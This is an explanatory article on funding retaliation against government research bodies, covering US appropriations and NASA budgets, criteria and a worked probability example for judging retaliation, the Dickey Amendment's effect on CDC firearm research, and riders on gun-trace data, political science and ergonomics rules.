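# Funding retaliation against government research and investigation bodies after unwelcome findings

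## How government research is paid for, and how to tell retaliation from an ordinary cut

Funding retaliation means using a public research or investigation body's funding or organization to punish it for its findings. These bodies include statistical offices, accident investigators, health agencies, climate laboratories and, since 2023, units that test AI models for dangerous abilities. All of them depend on politicians for money and staff, and many also need permission to publish. An unwelcome finding is one that harms the interests or public claims of the people who control the body, or of their allies. The people in control sometimes use their power over the body to retaliate.

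Retaliation is hard to prove because governments often cut research for reasons unrelated to its findings, and an official who cuts a program out of spite is unlikely to say so in writing. Anyone judging a case therefore needs to know how research funding normally works before deciding that a change to it is abnormal.

### One year's money in the United States

An appropriation is a law that allows a public body to spend a stated sum, usually for one year. The US Constitution forbids any payment from the Treasury without one. *The Appropriations Process* (Saturno and Lynch, 2023), a guide written for Congress, describes the steps. NASA's science budget for fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026) illustrates them.

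The budget cycle begins when the president sends Congress a spending plan, called the budget request, which Congress may ignore. The request is due in early February, but in 2025 it came out in May. In that request, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which writes the plan, proposed $3.9 billion for NASA science, down from $7.3 billion the year before.

The House and Senate Appropriations Committees then take over. Each divides its work among 12 subcommittees, one for each spending bill. A subcommittee questions agency officials, collects requests from other members and amends its chair's draft before sending it to the full committee. By the end of July 2025, House appropriators had settled on $6 billion for NASA science and Senate appropriators on $7.3 billion, according to Spaceflight Now's *Report argues NASA is illegally using President's Budget Request* (2025).

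Both chambers must pass identical text, which they rarely do by October 1. Saturno and Lynch found that Congress has finished all its regular bills on time in only four years since fiscal 1977. It usually fills the gap with a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that continues spending at roughly last year's rate. Without one, most of an agency's work has to stop. NASA went through both a shutdown and a continuing resolution in the autumn of 2025. Zhang (2026) reported in *Multiple science agencies escape Trump's proposed cuts* that President Donald Trump signed the full-year law in January 2026. The American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026) put the final figure for NASA science at $7.25 billion, a cut of about 1%, compared with the 47% cut the White House had requested.

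Fiscal 2027 has followed much the same course so far, according to figures Smith gathered in November in *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027* (2026). *Science Policy Faces a Post-Election Shake-Up in Congress* (Vergano, 2026) reports that most agencies' money runs out on December 11, 2026.

| NASA science | Request | House appropriators | Senate appropriators | Final law |
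|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 | $3.9 billion | $6.0 billion | $7.3 billion | $7.25 billion |
| Fiscal 2027 | $3.9 billion | $6.0 billion | $7.43 billion | Pending |

A president's budget request is good evidence of what the president wants, but it doesn't reliably predict what will happen. It still matters because in US law one statute creates an agency and a separate appropriation pays for it, and Congress need not fund everything it has authorized. A president who cannot abolish an agency can still propose zeroing it out, or giving it no money, which can end its work even though the law that created it still stands.

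Congress can also attach a rider, a clause that forbids or limits a particular use of the money. Riders usually take this form because House and Senate rules keep general lawmaking out of spending bills. A rider normally lapses with the act unless Congress repeats it. Riders can restrict researchers or the White House. AIP's *The Week of April 20, 2026* (2026) noted that House appropriators' general government bill for fiscal 2027 would block federal money for laboratories owned by China and other "foreign adversaries". Zhang's *Congress Set to Finalize Science Budgets Rejecting Trump Cuts* (2026) described a protection in the fiscal 2026 law that barred the National Science Foundation (NSF) from cutting any of its directorates by more than 5%. More protections may follow. Kovac's *House passes stopgap bill that pauses changes to federal science grant-making process* (2026) reported that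 in September 2026 the House passed a stopgap bill with a clause pausing a White House plan to give political appointees control of science grants. Senators of both parties were meanwhile drafting language to shield medical research from political influence, according to Roll Call's *Lame-duck effort brewing to protect NIH grantmaking* (2026).

Much of the detail is outside the law itself, in the reports that committees write to accompany their bills and in the joint explanatory statement that comes with the final act. These texts do not bind an agency unless the act adopts them by reference, though Saturno and Lynch observed that agencies tend to follow them. This may be changing. In *Congress Must Enact Strong Guardrails for 2027 in Spending Bills* (2026), three analysts at the left-leaning Center on Budget and Policy Priorities wrote that the Trump administration had often ignored instructions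 that appeared only in report language.

### What the executive can do without a new law

Congress controls the sum. The executive controls nearly everything else, and can do a good deal of harm without asking for a vote.

The government can shed staff formally through a reduction in force, the US procedure for laying off federal employees by abolishing their positions. NASA used one in March 2025 to eliminate its Office of the Chief Scientist. Far more people left because the government paid them to resign or retire early. NASA lost about 4,000 civil servants in 2025, nearly 22% of the total, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. The losses reportedly affected 25 of the 36 NASA projects that GAO reviewed.

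An administration can reorganize or relocate a research body. In April 2025 NASA closed the New York office that housed its climate laboratory, the Goddard Institute for Space Studies, and Congress later directed the agency to let the institute's employees continue their work with minimal disruption. An administration can also dismiss a body's leader, within limits that depend on the statute governing the post. Susan Monarez lost her job as director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention after less than a month, following reported disagreements with the health secretary over vaccine policy and scientific independence.

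Many agencies require publication clearance, which means staff need approval before they release a paper or talk to the press. Members of Congress raised the subject with NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, in April 2026 because he had earlier suggested that NASA should not be writing papers with definitive statements on the climate crisis. Isaacman replied that he had taken no position on which papers the agency should publish, according to Wattles's CNN report, *'They are going to be rejected again'*.

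Withholding money is legally the most doubtful of these powers. The executive generally may not spend less than Congress has appropriated, with narrow exceptions. The White House nonetheless canceled NSF's construction money for fiscal 2025, arguing that Congress had wrongly labeled it emergency spending. Leading Senate appropriators called the move illegal.

An agency can act on a budget request before Congress has voted on it. House Science Committee Democratic staff (2026) documented a case at NASA. The Electrified Powertrain Flight Demonstration was a $655 million project to fly two hybrid-electric aircraft, one from GE and one from a smaller firm, magniX. On May 30, 2025, OMB published a detailed request with no money for the project. The same day, the project's manager emailed the team that the agency wanted an orderly shutdown by September 30. NASA sent stop-work and termination notices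 over the summer, while appropriators in both chambers were writing their support for the project into committee reports. Congress provided $40 million for the project in January 2026, but by then its team had scattered. The magniX aircraft will not fly, and NASA will get only raw flight data from GE's.

The account comes from one party's staff, though it draws on internal emails and a recording as well as anonymous informants. NASA's associate administrator had called a similar report by Senate Democrats "false" in October 2025, and Isaacman told the House committee that adjusting priorities to the president's request was "standing practice". That is partly reasonable, since an agency that expects less money next year should plan for it. Cristina Chaplain, a former GAO auditor of NASA, also told CNN that the agency has some freedom to stop projects in early development, particularly where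 Congress's intent is unclear. That argument applies much better to another of the staff's cases, an X-ray telescope still at the concept stage, than to an aircraft project nearing its flight tests.

The episode shows how an agency can make a proposed cut partly irreversible even if Congress rejects it. It does not show retaliation, because OMB objected to "green aviation" as a use of public money, and nobody has identified a finding from the project that anyone wanted to punish.

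### Canada and the United Kingdom

In the United States, the president and congressional appropriators can disagree about funding, and their differences can be seen by comparing the president's request with the enacted law. Canada and the UK normally have no such record. Their cabinets sit in the legislature and usually command a majority in its elected chamber. Only ministers may propose spending. Other members may vote to reduce or reject an item but not to increase it, and a government that loses a vote on its main spending plans will usually treat that as a loss of confidence and resign or call an election.

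A minister in Canada or Britain who wants to end a research program can therefore leave it out of the spending plans and expect the legislature to agree. No legislative committee publishes a rival figure, and the main argument over funding happens privately, in cabinet or with the finance ministry. Minority governments, which are common in Canada, do have to bargain. But Canadian and British scientists mostly have no equivalent of the U.S. Senate appropriators who restored NASA's science budget, and outsiders have fewer documents to help them work out why a program ended.

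### What counts as retaliation

Retaliation here means a harmful act against a body's money, staff, leadership, structure or freedom to publish because of what it found or was expected to find. The reason for a cut can be hard to establish, since politicians often have several motives at once and a program may be both wasteful and embarrassing. The useful test is whether they would have done the same thing had the results come out the other way. A cut is retaliation if the legislature would have kept paying for a study with a more agreeable answer. If it would have stopped paying whatever the answer, it has made a choice about priorities, which it is entitled to do even if the choice is a bad one.

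Nobody can rerun history to check, so the case has to rest on indirect evidence, of which there are five main kinds.

Timing is the most obvious sign of retaliation and the easiest to overrate. Budgets are set every year, so a budget decision will follow any finding within twelve months. A cut in the ordinary budget round is therefore fairly weak evidence of retaliation, even if it comes shortly after an awkward report. The evidence is much stronger if someone is dismissed three days after the report, when no decision was due.

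A close fit between the cut and the offending work is usually better evidence of retaliation. General austerity tends to cut many programs by a percentage. It seldom removes the exact cost of one controversial line of research, which is why the $2.6 million that Congress took from federal injury research in 1996 still attracts attention. A close fit can also be innocent, because a legislature that thinks a program duplicates another will remove exactly that program. Checking whether anyone still does the work helps tell the two apart. In fiscal 2026 Congress transferred most of the weather research at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to the National Weather Service. The administration had also wanted to eliminate funding for the climate and ocean research in the same office, which would have ended that work, but Congress refused.

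The reasons officials give for a cut are some evidence of motive, even though officials choose them carefully. Some are frank, such as the fiscal 2026 request's complaint about "low-priority climate monitoring satellites". The absence of criticism can also be informative. In 2025, House appropriators proposed cutting the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, from $14.4 million to $8.2 million. *CSB and the 119th Congress* (2025), a post on the specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News, found no criticism of the board in the committee reports. It attributed the cut to a general drive to reduce spending and saw no "special animus". If officials do cite poor performance, the complaint should predate the unwelcome finding. The same fiscal 2026 law reduced US support for ITER, an international fusion reactor, but ITER had announced a four-year delay in 2024, so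 legislators might have lost patience without any hidden motive.

The best way to check a claim of austerity is to compare the cut with those at similar bodies. For fiscal 2027 the White House asked for cuts of 13% at the National Institutes of Health, 28% at NOAA, 37% at the US Geological Survey and 46% in NASA science. When cuts are this widespread, a 28% cut does not single out an agency. Similarly, OMB's request for fiscal 2026 would have cut NASA's Earth science, which includes its climate work, by 53%, but it would also have cut astrophysics, whose findings are not politically contested, by 66%. The remark about climate satellites is still evidence of hostility to climate findings, but the size of the Earth science cut adds almost nothing to that evidence.

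The fifth kind of evidence is who lobbied for the cut. If the industry or interest group that a finding hurt asked for the cut and cited the finding, the link is close to direct. Lobbying by itself proves less, because the same groups press appropriators on dozens of items every year, and legislators may have ignored them or already agreed with them.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a federal laboratory publishes a study that embarrasses the party in power, and its budget falls the next year. Based on experience with similar disputes, an observer estimates a 20% chance that the politicians intend to retaliate. If they do, a cut is 80% likely. If they don't, a cut is still 40% likely because money is tight.

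In a hypothetical group of 100 laboratories in this position, 20 face politicians bent on retaliation, and 16 of those lose money. Of the other 80, 32 also lose money. Retaliation therefore lies behind 16 of the 48 cuts. A cut raises the probability that a laboratory faces politicians bent on retaliation from 20% to 33%, which is far short of proof.

Now suppose the observer learns that the cut equals, to the dollar, the cost of the program that produced the study. If 1 in 4 retaliatory cuts and 1 in 50 ordinary cuts match in this way, the expected number of matches is 4 among the 16 retaliatory cuts and 0.64 among the 32 ordinary ones. The chance of retaliation is now 4 divided by 4.64, or about 86%.

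Nearly all of that jump depends on the "1 in 50". Legislatures do sometimes cancel whole programs for ordinary reasons, and if 1 in 10 ordinary cuts matched the cost of a single program, the answer would drop to 56%. With the original 1 in 50 but a prior chance of retaliation of 5%, it would be 57%. People who disagree about whether a real cut was retaliation often agree on the facts but differ on one of these two numbers.

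The five kinds of evidence are not independent, so it would also be a mistake to repeat the same calculation for each one. If a trade association writes to appropriators a month after a study appears and asks them to defund the program by name, that one letter may produce the suspicious timing, the exact fit and the lobbying.

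## The Dickey Amendment and federal firearm research

In 1996 Congress took $2.6 million from the injury center at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, and forbade the center to use its funds to "advocate or promote gun control". The clause became known as the Dickey Amendment, after its author, Representative Jay Dickey, an Arkansas Republican. It did not mention research, but the CDC paid for very little research on guns over the next two decades. The case is now the standard American example of legislators silencing scientists through a spending law. It mostly deserves that reputation, although the popular account wrongly says that Congress banned the research and oversimplifies the field's later collapse.

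### The study of guns in the home

Mark Rosenberg, a physician who had worked on smallpox eradication, returned to the CDC in 1983 to study violence, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Guns were a battleground at the CDC long before this* (2025). He later became the founding director of its National Center for Injury Prevention and Control. In Mother Jones' *The Scientist Whose Gun Research Terrified the NRA Explains Why Congress Just Gave Him Hope* (2018), Rosenberg recalled that cars and guns were the two big causes of injury deaths, but Congress was spending more than $200 million a year on cars and almost nothing on gun research. The center set aside about $2.6 million of its own budget for gun violence.

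One of the projects the CDC supported was a study of homicide led by the physician Arthur Kellermann. *Gun ownership as a risk factor for homicide in the home* (Kellermann, Rivara and colleagues, 1993) examined whether a gun protects a household or endangers it. The study used a case-control design, which compares people who have suffered some harm with similar people who have not. Of 1,860 homicides in three metropolitan counties, 444 took place in the victim's home. The team interviewed someone who could answer for the victim, then found a person of the same sex, race and age range in the same neighborhood. This produced 388 matched pairs.

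Victims' households more often had guns, but they also more often had illicit drug users, people with arrest records and a history of fights. After adjusting for these differences, the team found that the odds of finding a gun were 2.7 times as high in a victim's home as in a comparison home. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, was 1.6 to 4.4. Virtually all of the added risk came from killings by relatives or intimate acquaintances. Rosenberg later told ProPublica, in *What Researchers Learned About Gun Violence Before Congress Killed Funding*, that a gun raised the risk "almost 300 percent". That overstates the increase, since 2.7 times the risk is 170% more.

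The criminologists Kleck and Hogan (1999) criticized the estimate in *National case-control study of homicide offending and gun ownership*. They pointed out that some gun owners deny having a gun to interviewers, including 11.4% of registered owners in Kellermann's own check. Kleck calculated that underreporting of 7.7% overall could make the result statistically insignificant. This weakness is real but matters only if the neighbors hid their guns more often than the victims' families did. Kleck and Hogan also reviewed evidence that people buy guns because they live with danger, in which case the danger might explain both the gun and the killing. Matching by neighborhood removes part of that problem but cannot account for a threat from one particular person.

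Their own study compared people in prison for homicide with the general population and found an odds ratio of 1.36 for gun ownership, which they considered at least partly spurious. But it measured the risk of killing someone, while Kellermann's team had measured the risk of being killed. *Homicide and Suicide Risks Associated with Firearms in the Home* (Wiebe, 2003) is a closer comparison. It used national samples of 1,720 homicide victims and 8,084 living adults and found an odds ratio of 1.41. Kellermann answered critics by citing a 1997 study that linked legal handgun purchases to a long-lasting rise in the risk of violent death. A gun in the home is probably associated with a higher risk of homicide, but Kellermann's estimate of 2.7 looks too high for the country as a whole, and scientists would normally settle such a disagreement with more studies.

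### The campaign and the 1996 spending law

The National Rifle Association (NRA), the largest US gun-rights group, had criticized the CDC's work since the 1980s and stepped up its campaign after the 1993 paper. According to Rosenberg, it told members they could have the research or their guns but not both. Republicans won the House in 1994, and many of the new members saw the finding as an attack on gun rights. KFF Health News' *Why Even Public Health Experts Have Limited Insight Into Stopping Gun Violence* (2024) named John Dingell of Michigan, a former NRA board member, as one Democrat who helped them.

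On March 6, 1996, a House appropriations subcommittee heard from invited critics of the CDC's gun research, several of them doctors. One witness described the session in *Lab Accident*, an article in the NRA magazine *America's 1st Freedom*. Rosenberg testified in April, facing Dickey, who called himself the NRA's "point man" in Congress. The newspaper account *Their 1996 clash shaped the gun debate for years* reported that the NRA had urged its allies to target the $2.6 million the CDC spent each year on gun violence research.

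Some legislators wanted to close the CDC's injury center. Rosenberg described the Dickey Amendment as a compromise that kept the center open by giving nervous members something to show gun owners. Under the rider, none of the CDC's injury-prevention funds "may be used to advocate or promote gun control". Congress has repeated some version of it in every spending law since.

Dickey separately won an amendment in the full Appropriations Committee that moved $2.6 million from the injury center to area health education centers, which train health workers. Representative Nita Lowey, a New York Democrat, tried and failed to reverse the transfer on the House floor, joined by Michael Castle, a Delaware Republican, and Charles Schumer, another New York Democrat. Her explanation of the transfer is in the Congressional Record. Congress later restored the money but reserved it for research on traumatic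 brain injury, as Lockwood (2018) reported in *Arkansan ushered in guns-research curbs, came to regret 1990s push*.

The evidence of retaliation is stronger here than in nearly all other suspected cases. The amount Congress cut from the CDC's injury center matched what the center had spent on firearm studies the year before. The National Rifle Association, whose position the finding had weakened, asked for the cut. The committee moved the money to another health program, so Congress saved nothing and austerity could not have been the reason.

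### How a ban on advocacy stopped research

The rider's text added little to existing law, which already barred the CDC from lobbying. Its practical effect came from the word "promote", which Congress did not define. If a study reports that guns in the home raise the risk of homicide, a hostile legislator can easily say that it promotes gun control, even if it does not call for any law.

In *The Right to Research*, Rosenberg told The Politic that a member of Congress could write to a research center and accuse it of breaking the law. Answering could take months of staff time, whether or not the accusation had merit. Rosenberg summed up the message as "we can really harass you". Congress also decided the CDC's budget every year, so a manager who approved a small gun study risked losing money for unrelated work. Andrew Morral, who directs a gun research program at the RAND Corporation, told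 The Politic that administrators became unwilling to invest in a field where Congress might treat any finding as advocacy.

The CDC kept funding some firearm studies for about three years after the amendment, with what Rosenberg called a really limited budget. Then the agency got a new director, who in Rosenberg's view cared more about protecting his job than protecting the science. CDC leaders dismissed Rosenberg in 1999, and funding for gun research fell sharply. KFF Health News reported that some CDC administrators soon began alerting the NRA to studies before publication. James Mercy, who later ran the CDC's violence prevention division, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that his staff kept collecting data on guns but "didn't call it firearm data". Everytown for Gun Safety, a gun-control group, calculated that CDC funding for gun violence research fell by 96% between 1996 and 2012.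 From a base of $2.6 million, that would leave about $100,000 a year.

### The 2011 extension and the 2013 memorandum

In 2011 Congress extended the restriction to other federal health agencies, including the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most US medical research. *Gun Violence*, a summary by Congress's Joint Economic Committee, blamed both measures for a chilling effect, in which fear of punishment reduced research well beyond what the law forbade.

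President Barack Obama tried to revive federal firearm research after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012. In a January 2013 memorandum, he directed the CDC and other federal health agencies to study the causes of gun violence. He also asked Congress for $10 million for the work, but Congress did not provide it. The CDC helped fund a 2013 report on research priorities and later published an investigation of shootings in Wilmington, Delaware, but it did not rebuild its firearm research program.

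Other agencies funded somewhat more firearm research. *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research* (Betz, Ranney and Wintemute, 2016) counted three NIH-funded studies explicitly about firearm injury in the three years after the memorandum. The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the Justice Department, awarded nearly $2 million for firearms research in 2014.

House Republicans stretched the rider's meaning. *Spending bill's gun research line* (Greenberg, 2018), a PolitiFact article, quoted the 2015 House committee report, which described the clause as a bar on spending any of the money on gun research, even on collecting data that might one day support limits on access to guns. The rider itself contained neither restriction. But as Greenberg observed, the people who wrote the report also controlled the funding. Two years after the report, the committee went back to describing the clause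 as a ban on advocacy.

### Wording, money and caution

The Dickey Amendment's wording alone does little to explain why the CDC cut back its firearm research. The agency worked under the amendment for three years before its program shrank to almost nothing. In 2016 it told Senator Tom Carper that it could still fund studies of firearm injuries. By then NIH, which was under a similar restriction, had funded a few.

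The lost money explains more. Once Congress had reserved the $2.6 million for brain injury, the center had to take money for any new gun study from another program, though it had originally paid for gun research the same way. The Federalist's *No, Government Isn't 'Banned' From Studying Gun Violence*, by a critic of the CDC, noted that the agency's funding tripled between 1996 and 2010, and offered this as a reason to doubt that a $2.6 million cut could have frightened anyone. But the increase can equally suggest that the cut did frighten managers, since the CDC had the legal authority and could probably have found the money, yet they still avoided gun research.

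Managers' caution therefore seems to have done most of the damage to firearm research, and the cut had given them good reason to be cautious. Rosenberg told Lockwood that officials feared losing money they needed for other work. David Hemenway, who directs Harvard's Injury Control Research Center, told Greenberg that the CDC expected to "get hauled before Congress" if research it sponsored reflected badly on guns. Rosenberg puts much of the blame on the agency, calling its response "a failure at the CDC". The CDC fired him, so he is not a neutral witness, but the three years of continued research support his view that its leaders had a choice.

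### What happened to research output

If the chill reached researchers outside the government, its effect should be visible in the scientific literature. Chien, Gakh and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018*, made the most detailed count of papers on gun violence. They searched a large index of journals with 770 combinations of keywords, screened the results by hand and kept about 1,600 that concerned the United States. For each year they divided the number of gun papers by the number of all papers in the same fields to correct for the general growth of science. They then used joinpoint regression, which fits connected trend lines and estimates the years in which the slope changed.

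| Period | Annual change in gun violence's share of papers | Federal events |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–1996 | +17.8% | CDC builds its program |
| 1996–2002 | +3.0% (statistically no different from zero) | Rider and cut in 1996; Rosenberg dismissed in 1999 |
| 2002–2011 | −8.4% | Rider renewed each year |
| 2011–2018 | +20.4% | Rider extended to NIH in 2011; memorandum in 2013 |

Compounded over nine years, the decline after 2002 cut the field's share of the literature by a little more than half. Chien and colleagues pointed to the usual delay between a grant and the resulting papers to explain why the decline began six years after the rider, a gap that might otherwise count against blaming Congress. This explanation fits even better if the CDC actually withdrew in 1999, because studies funded shortly before then would still have been reaching journals in 2001 or 2002.

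The earlier change in slope is harder to interpret. Rapid growth ended in 1996, too soon for lost grants to have had much effect on publications. Fear might have reduced publications sooner than the loss of money did, but growth might also have slowed on its own after a sevenfold increase in 12 years. Gun crime was also falling, which may have reduced interest in the subject. Chien and colleagues attributed the later decline "at least in part" to limited federal funding, and their data cannot support a stronger claim.

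Whatever its effect on the CDC, the rider did not prevent gun violence research from recovering rapidly elsewhere. Gun violence's share of the literature began rising quickly around 2011, just as Congress was extending the rider to NIH and years before it appropriated new money. Researchers had found other funding. The Joyce Foundation in Chicago has given more than $33 million since the 1990s, and Garen Wintemute, a researcher at the University of California, Davis, spent about $2.45 million of his own money. The Sandy Hook shooting probably drew more people into the field, although the increase seems to have started earlier.

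Ted Alcorn, then at Everytown, ran a separate count of papers on gun violence, covering 1960 to 2014. In an interview, *Research Into Gun Violence Plunged Over 15 Year Period* (2016), Alcorn said the share of scientific research devoted to gun violence had fallen by 64% in the 15 years after the mid-1990s. The Huffington Post reported this as a 64% fall in the number of publications, which would be a much larger decline. According to Chien and colleagues, Alcorn had found that the number of papers stayed roughly level from 1999 to 2012 while the rest of science grew.

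In *Funding and Publication of Research on Gun Violence and Other Leading Causes of Death*, Stark and Shah (2017) used the death rates of the 30 leading causes of death in the United States to predict how much federal research funding each would receive and how many papers researchers would publish on it. Between 2004 and 2015, gun violence research received $22 million, or 1.6% of the predicted $1.4 billion. Researchers published 1,738 papers on gun violence, or 4.5% of the predicted 38,897. Sepsis killed about as many people, but gun violence research received about 0.7% as much funding as sepsis research.

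These figures are weak evidence about the effect of the Dickey Amendment, though advocates quote them constantly. Stark and Shah had no data from before 1996, so they could show that gun research was scarce but not that Congress had caused the scarcity. In their ranking, falls received the least money relative to their death toll, although no lobby campaigned against research on falls. Injury research in general gets little support, so part of the gap for guns would probably have existed without the amendment.

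*Scientific Publications on Firearms in Youth Before and After Congressional Action* (Ladapo, Rodwin and colleagues, 2013) is better suited to the question because it covers the years before and after Congress acted. It compared papers on firearms and young people with papers on other leading causes of death in the young. Stark and Shah summarized the result as a smaller increase in gun papers than expected between 1991 and 2010. That is consistent with a chilling effect on research, though it again indicates slow growth rather than collapse.

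### The Justice Department comparison

The 1996 rider applied to the CDC's injury funds, not to the Justice Department's. Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research*, traced publications to the federal agencies that funded them. The National Institute of Justice, the department's research agency, continued to fund firearm studies throughout, supporting one publication in their sample from 1985 to 1996 and 20 from 1997 to 2013. This suggests that politicians had not frightened everyone away from the subject of guns, since such fear should have reduced the department's research too.

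Publications funded by federal health agencies also rose, from 38 in the 12 years before the rider to 145 in the following 17, or from about three a year to more than eight. This increase does not rule out a chill, because the count combines the CDC with NIH, which was free of the restriction until 2011 and has a far larger research budget. Scientific publishing as a whole also grew substantially, and researchers may have been less careful about naming their funders in older papers. The paper's totals for health-funded publications also differ, with 470 in one place and 526 in another. Even so, the figures refute the claim that federally funded gun research ceased after 1996.

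They also suggest that the pressure worked mainly on the agency the NRA and its allies had targeted. The Justice Department could not make up for the CDC's absence, partly because its program was small and partly because it focused on different questions. Across the whole period, suicide featured in 57% of the health agencies' firearm publications but in only 4 of the 60 that the National Institute of Justice funded. Suicides make up more than half of US gun deaths, so a health agency's retreat left a gap that crime research was unlikely to fill.

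### The case against the CDC

The NRA and its allies argue that CDC officials had become campaigners and that Congress was right to stop them. Their main evidence is a remark Rosenberg made to a newspaper in 1994, calling for a revolution in how Americans look at guns, like the one that had changed smoking from a glamorous habit into something "dirty, deadly, and banned". The NRA's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, presented this in *Taxpayer-Funded Advocacy* (2021) as a demand that guns be "dirty, deadly, and banned", although Rosenberg's adjectives described smoking. Still, he had offered the campaign against cigarettes as a model, and gun owners could reasonably wonder whether the head of the program had already made up his mind.

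The 1993 paper gave critics more grounds for objection. As Kleck and Hogan noted, Kellermann's team had concluded that "people should be strongly discouraged from keeping guns in their homes". Doctors routinely give such advice, but this was a firm recommendation to base on a disputed estimate, and taxpayers had helped pay for the study.

Critics are also correct that Congress never banned the research. Some also deny that the amendment discouraged research, which is much harder to defend. The Federalist wrote that the Obama administration had "provided" $10 million for gun research in 2013, but that was the budget request, which Congress did not fund. The same article suggested that a drop in research after 1996 might mean that most of what the CDC had been funding was political. That would not explain why the CDC avoided the subject even after a president ordered it to resume the research,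 or why staff who were still collecting data on guns called the work something else.

The complaint about advocacy is a fair argument for the rider, which dealt with advocacy, but it does not justify the cut. Legislators who wanted less partisan researchers to study the same questions could have moved the $2.6 million to NIH or the Justice Department, or required outside reviewers to approve each grant. Congress instead gave the money to a program that did not study guns. It is also hard to believe that the NRA would have asked for the cut, or that Dickey would have proposed it, if Kellermann had found that guns kept families safe. The cut therefore meets the definition of retaliation, but whether the rider alone does is less clear.

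### Dickey's change of mind

Dickey at first considered the end of the research a victory for the Second Amendment, according to Lockwood. But he and Rosenberg met privately after the 1996 hearing, talked mostly about their children and gradually became friends. By 2015, long out of Congress, Dickey was writing with Rosenberg in The Washington Post that federal funding for research on preventing gun violence should increase dramatically. He told The Huffington Post that he had regrets, and in an open letter to Congress that December he argued that the research could have continued without infringing on gun owners' rights, much as highway research had continued without eliminating the car.

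Dickey later said that he had only meant to stop advocacy. That is hard to reconcile with his earlier satisfaction and with an amendment that also removed the research money. His regret is better evidence of the law's effects than of his intentions in 1996.

Both men proposed keeping the rider and adding money for research, so that legislators from conservative districts could vote for the funding while assuring gun owners that none of it would pay for a gun-control campaign. Dickey died in April 2017, a year before Congress clarified that the CDC could study gun violence.

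## Other spending-law clauses that block named research or data

The Dickey Amendment discouraged gun research without mentioning research. Other riders name what they block, such as a set of records, an academic discipline, the preparation of a regulation or a single draft report. The wording largely determines how much work an agency can still do. Not all of these clauses were retaliation, and one agency supported the clause that restricted it.

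### Gun-trace records

When police recover a gun, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) can trace it from the manufacturer to the first retail buyer through records that dealers must keep. In the 1990s ATF encouraged cities to trace every crime gun they recovered. In February 2000 it reported that about 1,020 of 83,200 licensed dealers, or 1.2%, accounted for more than half of the traces to dealers in 1998.

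Cities were then suing gun makers and dealers over local violence, and some lawsuits relied on trace data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Gun Control* (2009), a briefing for legislators. Chicago asked ATF for its records, and ATF refused. In 2002 a federal appeals court rejected ATF's main arguments for secrecy, but Congress intervened before the case ended.

A rider for fiscal 2003 barred ATF from releasing gun trace data, or reports of people buying several handguns at once, except for criminal investigations and the agency's own licensing work. The clause is known as the Tiahrt Amendment after Representative Todd Tiahrt, a Kansas Republican who sponsored the fiscal 2004 version. In 2007 a House committee defeated one proposal to loosen it and another to remove it, according to JURIST's *US House committee rejects bids to permit public access to gun sale data* (2007).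 For fiscal 2008 Congress added that ATF could publish aggregate statistics, but still barred it from releasing trace data for lawsuits against the gun industry. The restriction is still in force.

The rider most clearly affected the cities, which could no longer get the data to build new cases. New York kept using records it had obtained earlier under a court's confidentiality order. The effect on lawsuits is hard to measure after 2005, when Congress separately shielded the gun industry from most such claims. Researchers also lost a source of data. ATF had been giving them trace data under contract once the data were five years old, and it had published city-by-city reports on crime guns. Its report on the 2000 traces came out in July 2002, shortly before the rider, and by 2009 it had issued no more in that series. The timing suggests that the rider helped end the series, although its original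 wording arguably never prohibited such statistics. Nobody seems to have counted the studies that researchers abandoned.

The Tiahrt Amendment is a poor example of retaliation against ATF, because ATF wanted it. The agency argued that disclosing the records could expose investigations, and the Fraternal Order of Police, a large police union, agreed. The rider did protect the gun industry from an unwelcome finding, but it did so by keeping the records from people who might use them.

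### Political science

In March 2013 the Senate adopted an amendment by Tom Coburn, an Oklahoma Republican, that barred the National Science Foundation from funding its political science program, except for projects that the director certified "as promoting national security or the economic interests of the United States". The director had to publish a reason for each certification, as The Monkey Cage's *Updated Text of the Coburn Amendment* (2013) shows. Another paragraph let NSF move unspent political science money to other research, so the amendment was not designed to save money.

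No particular finding seems to have provoked the clause. A week earlier, Coburn had sent NSF's director a list of projects he considered wasteful, several of them in political science, Higher Ed Dive reported. Its cosponsors were John McCain, a Republican, and Mark Begich, a Democrat, according to The Monkey Cage's *Political Science, NSF Funding, and the National Interest* (2013). Coburn would probably have objected to these studies whatever they found, so the clause counts as a choice about priorities rather than retaliation.

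The clause required only that projects promote security or the economy, a looser standard than many scholars feared. The American Historical Association (2013) told its members that projects had to be "vital" to one or the other. ScienceInsider's *NSF Cedes Little Ground on Political Science Reviews* (2013) reported that NSF trained its reviewers to apply the new criteria, and quoted a critic of the amendment who thought its language allowed a broad interpretation.

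In July 2013, NSF abruptly canceled one of its two annual calls for political science grants. It gave no explanation, but Scientific American reported that many researchers blamed Coburn. An across-the-board cut of about 5% to NSF's budget may have contributed, but it does not explain why political science lost half its calls. The rider lapsed after less than a year, when Congress left it out of the full-year spending law passed in January 2014.

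### Workplace ergonomics

The ergonomics riders of the 1990s blocked work that could lead to a regulation. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) wanted employers to reduce injuries from lifting, typing and other repeated movements. It released a draft standard in March 1995 and estimated that compliance would cost $4.5 billion a year. A study for the trucking industry put the cost to that industry alone above $6 billion.

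Representative Henry Bonilla, a Texas Republican, led the opposition to OSHA's ergonomics rules with an amendment every year, according to Government Executive's *OSHA runs into repetitive problem in House* (2000). The fiscal 1996 law forbade OSHA to spend money on the "development, promulgation, or issuance" of any ergonomics standard or guideline. It also barred spending on rules for recording and reporting the injuries, which would have produced better data. Congressional Digest's *Recent Congressional Action on Ergonomics* (2001) lists riders for fiscal 1995, 1996 and 1998. There was none for fiscal 1997 because the House voted 216 to 205 in July 1996 to strike the proposed rider.

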